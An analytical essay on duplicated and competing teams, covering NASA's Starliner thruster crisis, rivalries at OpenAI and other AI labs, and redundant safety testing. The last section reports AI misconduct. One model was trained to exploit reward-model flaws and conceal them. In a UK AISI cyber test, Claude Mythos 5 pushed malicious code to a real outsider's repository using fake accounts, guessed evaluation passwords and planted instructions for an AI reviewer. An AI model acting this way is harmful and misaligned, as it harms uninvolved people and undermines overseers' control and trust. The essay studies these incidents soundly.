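Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams took off in Starliner on June 5, 2024, for a test flight of about ten days. The next day, as they approached the station, two thrusters stopped working. Flight rules would normally have required them to abandon the approach, because another failure could leave them without full control, but NASA waived the rules. Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station* quotes Wilmore's account of losing the fourth thruster, after which the capsule could no longer move forward. Payload reports that five of the capsule's 28 thrusters failed in all. Four of them worked again after a remote reset, and Starliner docked.

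The guidance system stopped using the thrusters because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside limits set in the software, not because they had physically broken (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). Heat had probably turned some of the oxidizer into vapour before it reached the chambers, and Teflon seals had swollen and restricted the flow. A capsule with 28 thrusters can tolerate losing a few, but here the same heat and valve design affected several at once, which made this a common-mode failure within one of NASA's two redundant spacecraft.

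The investigators later approved of the decision to dock. Backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have made the thruster problems worse.

### Bringing the crew home

With Starliner docked, NASA had time to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it or wait for a Dragon. The evidence was mixed. The docked capsule's thrusters all produced close to normal thrust when controllers fired them, including one that had earlier fallen to 80%. But when engineers in New Mexico ran a thruster through the firings needed for the trips up and down, it lost thrust much as the ones in orbit had. They also found the swollen Teflon. The Space Review reported at the time that Steve Stich, the manager of the Commercial Crew Program, said this "upped the level of discomfort".

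The dispute was partly about the burden of proof. Some participants felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. A few weeks into the flight, Stich told reporters that the plan was still to bring the astronauts home on Starliner. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, thought the agency should have ruled Starliner out unless it learned how to prevent the failures from recurring. The choice of default matters most when the tests are inconclusive, because the crew then comes home on whichever capsule the managers had already planned to use.

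The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return. Interviewees recalled yelling, and one said that opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Another official, quoted by Roulette, said, "There wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams."

NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024. On the way down, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving only one to control the capsule in that direction. If that one had failed too, a crew on board would have died. It kept working, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived, but NASA had Dragon and didn't have to take the risk. The two astronauts came home on a Dragon on March 18, 2025. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) gives their stay in space as 286 days.

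### What the investigators found

In February 2025, NASA appointed an independent team to investigate. The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers, and finished in November. NASA released its report of more than 300 pages on February 19, 2026, with many of the technical details blacked out.

The investigators identified three root causes. NASA had managed the contract too loosely to learn what it needed to know about the capsule. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, which let the thrusters operate outside the range Boeing had qualified them for. And the Commercial Crew Program's culture of seeking two successful providers led it to accept more risk.

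NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* summarizes a later audit, published in June 2026, that gives an example of the loose management. The audit found that NASA had a contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data but did not exercise it. NASA had been overconfident because Boeing had long experience in space and was using parts that had flown before. The audit also found that Starliner's propulsion system lacked the required protection against two failures during the burn that brings it out of orbit. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch.

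According to the findings listed by SpaceQ (2026), a Canadian news site, selective data sharing and perceived favouritism reduced trust between NASA and Boeing. NASA staff outside the Commercial Crew Program felt excluded from important decisions, while those inside it felt overwhelmed by outsiders' input. During the emergency, the roles of the programme, the separate programme that runs the station, and Boeing overlapped, so it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

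The selective sharing in these findings was between a company and its customer. None of the findings concerns SpaceX hiding information from Boeing or damaging its work. Contest theory predicts trouble between rivals, so it explains little of what went wrong here.

The report's 61 recommendations range from fixing the thrusters and helium leaks to changing how the programme is organized. The investigators also recommended that NASA classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and Isaacman agreed. The category includes the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, as well as any accident that costs at least $2 million and some departures from controlled flight. Starliner's problems had cost the government about $200 million. Isaacman pointed out that the category also included a research aircraft's recent wheels-up landing, which injured nobody.

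According to NASA OIG, the classification took 21 months, partly because the rules were ambiguous. Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation also contributed to the delay, and that the programme had at first investigated itself. Precourt thought declaring a mishap or a serious close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who should decide how the crew returned.

### What Isaacman added

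Isaacman presented the report with a letter to NASA's staff and a press conference, and news coverage often mixed his judgements with the investigators'. The table separates some of his judgements from theirs.

| Subject | Investigators' report | Isaacman |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting two providers | The programme's culture led it to accept more risk | NASA let the goal influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight |
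| Concern for the crew | Crew safety was the main focus of discussion throughout the flight | Advocacy for the programme put the crew at risk in ways people did not fully understand at the time |
| Outcome | The mission ultimately kept the crew safe | It could have ended very differently without the recovered thrusters |
| Responsibility | Root causes at both NASA and Boeing | Much of the responsibility is NASA's, and leadership failed all the way up to the administrator at the time |

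The quotation about the mission's outcome comes from Michigan Public (2026), and Isaacman's wording on the two-provider goal from NASA's press release. Isaacman also said that the most troubling failure was one of leadership rather than hardware. He had not been in charge during the flight, so he risked little by criticizing those who were, and he had flown on Dragon twice as a private astronaut. But he continued to support having two providers, which would be surprising if he wanted to get rid of Boeing.

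The investigators' evidence has limits as well. People gave their interviews after the thrusters had failed, when it was easy to see earlier decisions as reckless. Witnesses often said that managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched, but the witnesses may have misread the managers' motives.

### How a backup can bias its referee

NASA had good reason to want a second capsule, since it could protect every later crew. But the same people had to both judge whether Starliner was safe and preserve the two-provider plan, and finding the capsule unsafe would damage the plan.

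Suppose NASA counts waiting for a Dragon as a loss of 1 unit and losing the crew as a loss of 1,000. A neutral manager would bring the crew home on Starliner only if that added less than 1 in 1,000 to the risk of losing them. Now suppose an empty return would also end the Starliner programme. A manager who values having a second provider at 9 units would then accept an added risk of up to 1 in 100, ten times the neutral manager's limit.

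A manager who did this openly would at least have to defend the 9 units. The preference is harder to notice if it changes the risk estimate instead. For example, if the added risk is really 1 in 100 but optimistic presentations persuade everyone that it is 1 in 2,000, Starliner passes even the neutral manager's test. Interviewees described something like this, saying that strong personalities at Boeing and in the programme presented data too optimistically. Some of them took it for lobbying.

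The bias may have influenced decisions throughout the project. Before launch, it gave NASA a reason to accept unexplained thruster failures. In orbit, it favoured a plan in which Starliner brought the crew home unless someone proved it unsafe. Afterwards, it gave the programme a reason not to call the flight a mishap. But pressure to launch and ordinary optimism could have produced the same decisions, and the investigators couldn't test what NASA would have decided without the two-provider goal.

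Having exactly two providers made the problem worse, because NASA could not reject one and still have two. In 2014 it had turned down a third company, Sierra Nevada, which offered a small spaceplane, Dream Chaser. A third provider would have made Starliner easier to give up, but NASA would have had to pay for it. With Dragon working, NASA could threaten to drop Starliner if Boeing did not improve it, as Ting described, but that threat became much weaker once NASA treated having two providers as a goal.

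Dependence on a sole provider can also bias the agency that judges it, perhaps more strongly. At the time of the Challenger accident, which Heimann studied, the shuttle was the only American spacecraft that carried astronauts, so grounding it meant flying nobody. With Dragon available, NASA could decide against returning the crew on Starliner without stranding them, and it did so after a summer of bitter disagreement. The backup made it easier to protect these two astronauts, but it did not make losing a provider any less damaging.

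One remedy is to give the safety decision to people who are not responsible for keeping the provider in the program. The American weapons laboratories review each other's warheads with no funding at stake, whereas Starliner's future could depend on how its crew came home. Independent judges would still need to know enough about the capsule to decide, and NASA's loose management had made that knowledge hard to acquire.

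### With only one provider

If NASA had chosen only one provider, the consequences for Wilmore and Williams would have depended on which company it was. NASA might well have chosen Boeing, which had more experience and received the larger contract. It would then have had no American capsule between 2020 and 2024. The astronauts would have had to return on Starliner or a Soyuz, and NASA's managers would have been under even more pressure to trust Starliner's thrusters.

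Dragon rescued the two astronauts from a danger they faced only because NASA wanted Starliner as a backup for Dragon. That doesn't make the second contract a mistake, since nobody knew in 2014 which company would succeed. But by 2024 NASA knew that Dragon worked, so it could have waited longer for Starliner. So far, only Dragon has been able to back up the other spacecraft.

### The contract and the goal

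The fixed-price contract may explain as much of the trouble as the wish for two providers. Boeing had to cover most of its own extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025, so it had a financial reason to avoid more tests and redesigns. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a supplier in this position skimps on care that its customer can't easily measure. But Boeing also had a strong reason to be careful, because a fatal accident would have cost it far more than a test.

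But SpaceX had the same kind of contract for $1.6 billion less, and by June 2026 it had completed 12 crewed missions. The fixed price can't be the whole explanation. Loose oversight may have been more dangerous at Boeing because NASA trusted the company's experience, although two companies are too few to separate the effect of the contract from differences in engineering.

The contract and the two-provider goal probably did harm at different stages. Loose oversight under the contract let faults survive the design years, when NASA could have corrected them more cheaply. Isaacman thought the goal had the most influence during and just after the crewed flight, when NASA knew about the faults and had to decide what to do. Changing the contract would help NASA learn about problems sooner, but it would not make managers more willing to reject a provider they wanted to keep.

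The goal also weakened the financial discipline that a fixed price is supposed to impose. NASA OIG questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorized additional flights before it was certain they would take place. NASA also spent an extra $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights that would replace Starliner's.

### Starliner at the end of 2026

Boeing did not dispute the report. The company thanked NASA for the investigation in its statement and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "significant cultural changes" that matched the findings. It also said it remained committed to "NASA's vision for two commercial crew providers". NASASpaceflight noted that the statement did not address Isaacman's criticisms of leadership.

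In September 2026, NASA and Boeing announced plans to fly Starliner without a crew in December or January, and Emily B reported in October that they were aiming for January 2027. Boeing has added barriers and heat-conducting parts to keep the thrusters cooler, and changed the software so that they fire less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered the thrusters' temperature by about 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Boeing is also redesigning the service module's valves, but plans to fly the new ones for the first time on the next crewed flight, in mid-2028.

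NASA plans to retire the station in 2030, so Starliner would have little time to serve as a backup there. Emily B expects only three handovers between the two companies' capsules before then, instead of the dozens NASA once imagined. But NASA also wants Starliner for the commercial stations that may follow, and SpaceX plans to retire Dragon by 2030. Starliner could then be the only American capsule available for those stations, so NASA would find it even harder to reject.

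## Competing teams in AI companies' capabilities work

NASA published a detailed report on what went wrong with Starliner, but no AI company has published anything comparable about its internal rivalries. The nearest equivalent is a law firm's review of events at OpenAI, whose board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in April 2026 that the lawyers briefed two directors orally and that nobody wrote a report.

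Most of what outsiders know about rivalry at OpenAI comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of its founders, brought against the company in 2024. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and produced sworn testimony and internal emails. Journalists and former employees have added accounts. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and warned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Many of the witnesses also had reasons to take sides. Nobody has compared AI projects that had one team with similar projects that had two, so the evidence can suggest how rivalry arises but not how often it does harm.

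### The memo about Altman

In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent three fellow board members a 52-page memo about Altman. He accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he wrote the memo, in which he blamed this behaviour for a loss of trust and productivity.

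Lawyers had already asked Sutskever about the memo's examples in a deposition on October 1, 2025. One example concerned Jakub Pachocki, whom Altman had promoted to lead much of OpenAI's research. Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". If this left the two men with different ideas of who was in charge, the top of the research organization had unowned overlap.

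Another example concerned Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Greg Brockman, another of its leaders, fired. Sutskever testified that he was faulting Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought Altman should have rejected them outright, although he admitted that he did not know precisely what they were. Several people had competing claims to the same job, and Altman, the only person who could settle the matter, apparently did not.

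Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. He had not checked her account with several of the people it described, because it "didn't occur" to him. He testified that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The example about Pachocki is stronger evidence because Sutskever was one of the two people involved, though he probably had to learn from Pachocki what Altman had told him. Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which may have made him quick to see a pattern.

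Murati gave similar evidence. In recorded testimony played at the trial, she said she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Futurism reports that she answered yes when lawyers asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted other executives against one another. But her testimony corroborates the memo less than an independent witness's would, because she had supplied much of the memo's material. If she misjudged Altman, Sutskever's memo repeated her mistake, much as two programs written from the same faulty specification fail together.

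Murati now runs her own AI company, which gives her an interest in how people see OpenAI. But The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust* reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so her complaints are harder to dismiss as part of a campaign to remove him.

### One job, two people

Farrow and Marantz discuss their article on the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They read Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of documents connected with Amodei. The allegations they list include one that Altman offered the same job to two people. They found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either set of documents and thought a reader might see any one of these incidents as unimportant by itself.

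Altman told them that he had been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. He described his changing commitments as a good-faith response to a fast-changing field. According to AIChief, he again called himself "conflict-averse" in a blog post after the article came out, and said this had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". These replies concern a general tendency and do not establish whether he made the two job offers.

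The explanation is plausible, though. A manager who hates conflict can tell two people what each hopes to hear, and so create the same kind of overlap that Franklin Roosevelt created on purpose. But Roosevelt meant to choose between the rivals, and this manager is trying to avoid choosing, so the overlap is likely to last until one of the two people forces a decision. Until then, both may spend months hiring staff and making plans for a job that only one of them can have.

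If Altman did offer one job to two people, it would have been a contest only if each knew about the other and knew how he would choose. Otherwise it was unowned overlap. Altman has also described his way of running OpenAI as "dynamic", which included giving some people leadership roles temporarily and later hiring others to fill them. A temporary appointment like this can be a reasonable contest if the person appointed knows it is a trial.

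### Microsoft's explanation

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had a very different understanding of the dispute, in which Sutskever had fallen out with Altman over computer chips and Pachocki's promotion. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Scott emailed colleagues his "best understanding" of the reasons two days after the board fired Altman. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces its opening, and *Why Sam Altman was fired* prints a longer text.

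The chips were GPUs, which AI companies use to train models and to run them for customers. OpenAI's Research division trained new models, and its Applied division ran products such as ChatGPT. The products' success had drawn staff and chips to Applied. Researchers, whose appetite for GPUs Scott called "literally insatiable", blamed Applied when they had to wait. Scott thought this was short-sighted, because OpenAI would have had far fewer chips to share without Applied's products. He called the tension "perfectly natural" and said he could tell similar stories about every place he had worked.

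The two divisions had different tasks, so this was competition for a shared resource rather than redundant assignment. The AI agents that shared a computing budget in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments competed in the same way. Giving each division a clearer job would not have ended the quarrel, since both would still have needed the chips. Scott praised Altman's answer, which was to get more chips. But if researchers will use any number of chips, a bigger supply only postpones the decision about who gets them. Altman also reportedly moved computing power between teams with little warning. A team that might lose its chips next week has a reason to make its results look better than they are, although no public evidence shows that OpenAI's teams did this.

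Scott wrote that Altman had been right to promote Pachocki to lead the main research directions, because Pachocki had solved a problem on which Sutskever had spent years with "little or no progress". Scott added that Sutskever had taken the promotion very hard. In this account, the two researchers were competing, and Altman sensibly chose the one with the better result.

Scott thought the problem was that Altman had decided against a board member, Sutskever. In a normal company, an employee who disagreed with the chief executive's decision would have to accept it or leave. Sutskever could instead ask his fellow directors to remove Altman. Scott thought the directors were too inexperienced to see that firing Altman would worsen the problems that concerned them.

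Sutskever and Scott may both be partly right. Two senior researchers could work on the same problem for months without a clear understanding of who led, and then learn from a promotion that they had been in a contest. How far each account is right depends largely on what Altman told Sutskever before promoting Pachocki, and Scott was not there. Scott worked for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and was trying to rescue that investment when he wrote. Pachocki resigned in protest when the board fired Altman, which suggests that he trusted Altman more than Sutskever did, but he had also gained from Altman's decision to promote him.

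The dispute nearly broke up the company, as most employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed the letter supporting Altman and, according to Fortune, later said he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Sutskever left in 2024 and started another AI company.

A weapons designer at Los Alamos who lost a contest to Livermore could try again with the next warhead, but could hardly set up a third laboratory. A leading AI researcher who loses an internal contest can raise money and use years of experience to start a competing company. A badly handled contest is therefore more damaging to an AI company. This doesn't show that rivalry drove Sutskever away, however. He testified that he left because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better.

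### Several versions of Codex

Duplication at OpenAI seems to have gone much better at a lower level. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer there from May 2024 to June 2025, took part in the seven-week sprint that produced Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant (Shibu, 2025, *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*). In a July 2025 blog post, he recalled that several Codex prototypes were circulating before the company decided to push for a launch. Small groups usually started such projects without asking permission, and more people joined the ones that showed promise.

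In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), a member of the Codex team also remembered "a lot of prototyping" before the project "came together as a team". The prototypes thus gave way to one product that quite a few people worked on.

Nobody had assigned the prototypes, so they began as unowned overlap, and they turned into an informal contest when people chose which one to join. OpenAI didn't need a backup once it had a product, so it lost little by dropping the alternatives. As the TopCoder contests suggested, several attempts make sense at this stage because nobody yet knows the right approach. A prototype also needs few resources, because a few engineers can build one around a model the company has already trained.

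The prototypes may have caused less bitterness than the promotion mainly because an engineer whose prototype loses can join the winning team the next day, while two executives who want the same job can't both get it. But neither account covers what happened to the people whose versions OpenAI dropped. French-Owen had worked on the version that launched, and engineers write fewer blog posts about duplicated projects that led nowhere.

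### One large run and many small experiments

French-Owen described a similar pattern in model training. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Reflections on OpenAI*, he explained that most ideas start as small experiments and the promising ones go into a bigger run. Many people can run small experiments in parallel, but the bigger run combines their work in a single model.

In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who has led the training of openly published models at the research institute Ai2, explains how pretraining differs from post-training. A company first pretrains a model on an enormous amount of text, then uses post-training to improve its skills and behaviour. The company may have only a few pretraining runs a year, so every improvement to pretraining has to be ready for one of them. Post-training is cheaper, and teams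 can improve it almost continuously.

Lambert gives figures for Tülu 3, a post-training project that lasted about four months in 2024. His team evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of models, including some from competitors. The table gives each model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Size of model | Share of experiments | GPUs per run | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
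| 8 billion | About 80% or more | 8 or 32 | Less than a day |
| 70 billion | About 19% | 32 or 64 | 2 to 3 days |
| 405 billion | A handful | 256 | Several days |

A three-day run at the largest size would have used as much computing as 24 one-day runs on 32 GPUs. The difference in computing is even greater in pretraining, which Tülu 3 avoided by starting from models that Meta had already pretrained.

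In the earlier arithmetic about contests, a second attempt raised the expected quality from 1/2 to 2/3. With large runs, a company that splits its chips between two full designs gives each half the computing power, which makes both worse, so the contest helps only if that loss is less than 1/6. If the company instead tests ten designs in experiments that each use 1% of its computing power, and the experiments rank the designs correctly, the best design has an expected quality of 10/11 and the company still has 90% of its computing power for the final run.

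Choosing a winner from small experiments works only if they predict large results. Lambert found that post-training results transferred extremely well from small models to large ones, but that switching to a different pretrained model was harder. French-Owen warned that a big run produces "weird edge cases" and other surprises. A company can therefore pick the wrong winner and discover the mistake only after it has committed most of its chips.

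A second large training run would offer some protection if the first one failed. If the cause is faulty equipment, though, the company can restart the first run from a saved copy. A saved copy doesn't help if the design was wrong, but a second team that had learned from the same experiments might well have chosen the same design. None of the episodes at OpenAI involved a real backup, probably in part because large runs are expensive.

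### Fighting for a place in the model

Many teams' work has to go into one model, so the teams can end up competing for a place in it. A team that misses one of the few pretraining runs may wait months for the next. Lambert warns against letting teams "territorially force their way" into a big project, and against including someone's work just so they can point to a contribution. He thinks the whole process will collapse if senior directors hold up a model's release until it includes results from their own departments.

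Managers can settle a contest between prototypes by choosing one and dropping the rest. When teams compete to improve a model, managers may be tempted to avoid an argument by accepting some of each team's changes. Combining them can make the model worse, since changes that help separately may interfere with each other. It also makes it hard to tell afterwards whose change caused the problem.

Lambert also advises companies to avoid information silos, because researchers need to build quickly on each other's successes. But two teams competing for the same place in a training run each have a reason to withhold a useful finding until their own proposal is accepted. Silos can also form without rivalry, because the best researchers often know things that nobody has had time to write down.

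His remedies are mostly about where to separate people. He recommends keeping the core training team small and separating teams only where they don't have to design something together, such as when one develops post-training methods and another works on the model's character. He also recommends giving long-term research its own staff, because otherwise work on the next model will take all their time. Finally, he warns against relying too heavily on a single test of a model's ability. A contest judged by one test would reward teams for raising that score, even if the model got worse at everything else.

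Lambert bases this advice on his own projects and on off-the-record conversations with leaders at the largest AI companies. Readers can't check those conversations. He also judges companies' cultures partly by how often they release good models, but a company with plenty of chips and talented staff might release them despite a territorial culture.

### Merging the teams

Two companies have tried to solve the problem by reorganizing. Until April 2023, Google had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which both trained large language models using Google's computing power. Google then merged them into Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. The merged laboratory released its first Gemini models that December.

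Before the merger, the arrangement looks closer to unowned overlap than to planned backup. Either laboratory could in principle have served as a backup for the other, but there is no public sign that Google planned this or had a fixed rule for choosing between their models. Lambert thinks Google took the longest of the leading companies to get its organization right, and he mentions its reorganizations and its muddled launch of Bard, a chatbot released shortly before the merger. He now counts the Gemini team among those that seem to manage this work well. The merger may have helped, but Google was also responding to ChatGPT, which would have pushed even two separate laboratories to work faster.

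Lambert took the long gaps between Meta's releases as a sign that the company was still looking for a culture that would make the most of its talent. In mid-2025, Meta combined its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. Within months it split the division into groups for training models, research, products and infrastructure, and then cut about 600 jobs. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

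Giving each group a different task should reduce overlap that nobody is responsible for, but the groups still have to share chips, as Research and Applied did at OpenAI. Meta also recruited many expensive researchers and spent heavily on computing around the time it reorganized, so even if its models improve, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much the new structure contributed.

A company that merges its teams also loses the comparison between them, which was Landau's other reason for duplication. This loss is smaller for an AI company than for a nuclear weapons laboratory, because the AI company can test its model against competitors' models on the day they come out. Those tests can show that another company has found a better approach, but usually not what the approach was. A second team inside the company could have explained its approach, if the two teams were still willing to talk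 to each other.

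## Duplicated and independent safety work at AI companies

Few companies can afford to train their largest model twice, but several teams can examine copies of a trained model at the same time. Redundant assignment should therefore be much cheaper in safety work than in training. Companies have published little about how often they assign the same safety work to more than one team, and most of the evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI.

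### Four teams and a planted flaw

The clearest test comes from Anthropic. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause.

The objective involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give more answers like the highest-scoring ones. Reward models have flaws, so a model can earn high scores with answers that people wouldn't want. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws, including one that gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on documents that described them. The model learned to exploit these flaws, including some it had only read about, and added chocolate even to dishes where it didn't belong. Marks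 and colleagues then trained it not to admit what it was doing.

The four teams had three days to find the model's objective. Three could inspect the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

Between them, the successful teams tried to provoke odd behaviour with unusual prompts and searched the training data for anything suspicious. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret.

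The fourth team probably failed at least partly because it could only converse with the model, which had learned to hide its objective in conversation. But a single team's result can't show how much was due to limited access and how much to skill or luck. In a later study that was not blind, Marks and colleagues found that the model revealed more when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned secrecy only in its role as an assistant.

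The arrangement worked as a backup, since one successful team was enough. It is weaker evidence of how many teams a company needs. Even if teams with full access failed 63% of the time, three of them would all succeed in about one experiment in 20. All four teams examined the same model, which is a single case in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, so the experiment can't show whether the other teams would also miss a flaw that one team misses. Researchers would have to plant many different flaws to find out.

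The planted flaw was also unusual because there were documents describing it, and there might be none for a flaw that arises by accident. But because the researchers had planted it, they knew exactly what there was to find. With a real model, they could at best estimate how much everyone had missed, for example by capture–recapture.

A later episode suggests that many checks can share the same blind spot. Before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for people from its alignment, interpretability and security teams to test it. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for the model, describes about a dozen assessments running in parallel. None of them caught the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. If some behaviours appear only after days of ordinary work, another assessment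 on the same day would probably have missed them too.

### Swapping models with a rival

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

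OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On questions that test whether a model makes up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made up more facts.

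Anthropic was concerned that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 might cooperate with people trying to misuse them. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) cites detailed instructions for making drugs as an example. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic also found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model it tested except o3.

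OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. This may well be true, though a company has an obvious reason to say it. OpenAI seems to have most valued the test scenarios that went beyond what it usually tested, such as those about whistleblowing.

The exchange also showed how hard it is to use one company's tests on another company's model. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude the conversations that people had used to get particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. The Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had designed the attacks for them. A model can therefore look safe on a rival's test just because its weaknesses are different. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak test the Claude models caught up with o3 after OpenAI accounted for these errors.

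All the models were already public, so neither company's findings could have delayed their release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published the results. The companies also had mixed incentives. Each could gain customers by making the other look bad, but each knew that the other was about to publish a report on it too. That discourages unfair criticism and perhaps some fair criticism. The weapons laboratories avoid part of this problem because their mutual reviews don't affect funding.

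### Two reports on one incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked several models to break into simulated computer networks. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 failed to get in by the permitted routes and guessed that the target used software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to a repository there and created fake accounts to push for the code's approval. The repository belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

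The developer never accepted the code, and investigators found no real harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model behaved this way.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the attack in a simulation for AISI. They edited the model's own summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 added, although by then it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

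Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the developer was part of the simulation. It cited a file of instructions for Claude in the repository, although many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. It also cited the dates, which it correctly read as being in 2026.

AISI also tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while each of the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real test. Still, the comparison shows that models from both companies had the problem.

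Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test, while AISI's analysis concentrated on the worst one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic found that in six of the other eight runs the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer.

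The two organizations disagreed about why newer models did better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of AISI's runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the newer models did better because they realized they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. If only Anthropic had published a report, readers might have accepted the improvement as real.

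AISI couldn't settle the question because it had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, and they called for research by people with access to the training process. Anthropic has that access, but it also has more to gain from a finding that its training has improved.

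Even the size of the improvement depended on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in an earlier assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulated runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Mythos 5.1's harmful behavior looks nearly eliminated in AISI's test but still serious in Anthropic's. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different scenarios and counted different actions.

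The two reports on the incident were not fully independent. The organizations discussed their findings while they worked. AISI ran its simulations with a version of Petri, a tool published by Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to simulate the outside world and classify the results. If Opus 5 tends to miss some kind of misbehaviour in other Claude models, AISI's researchers could have missed it too.

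Both organizations also had a stake in how people divided the blame. AISI had left internet access on. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI had also given some runs faulty instructions, which prohibited using the network needed for the solution. Both organizations are sharing material with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a third review.

### Finding mistakes before the reviewer does

Preparing material for METR had already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed, without METR examining any transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of records. Staff came across those records in August and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic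 then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Designers at the weapons laboratories also often find their own mistakes while preparing for a review.

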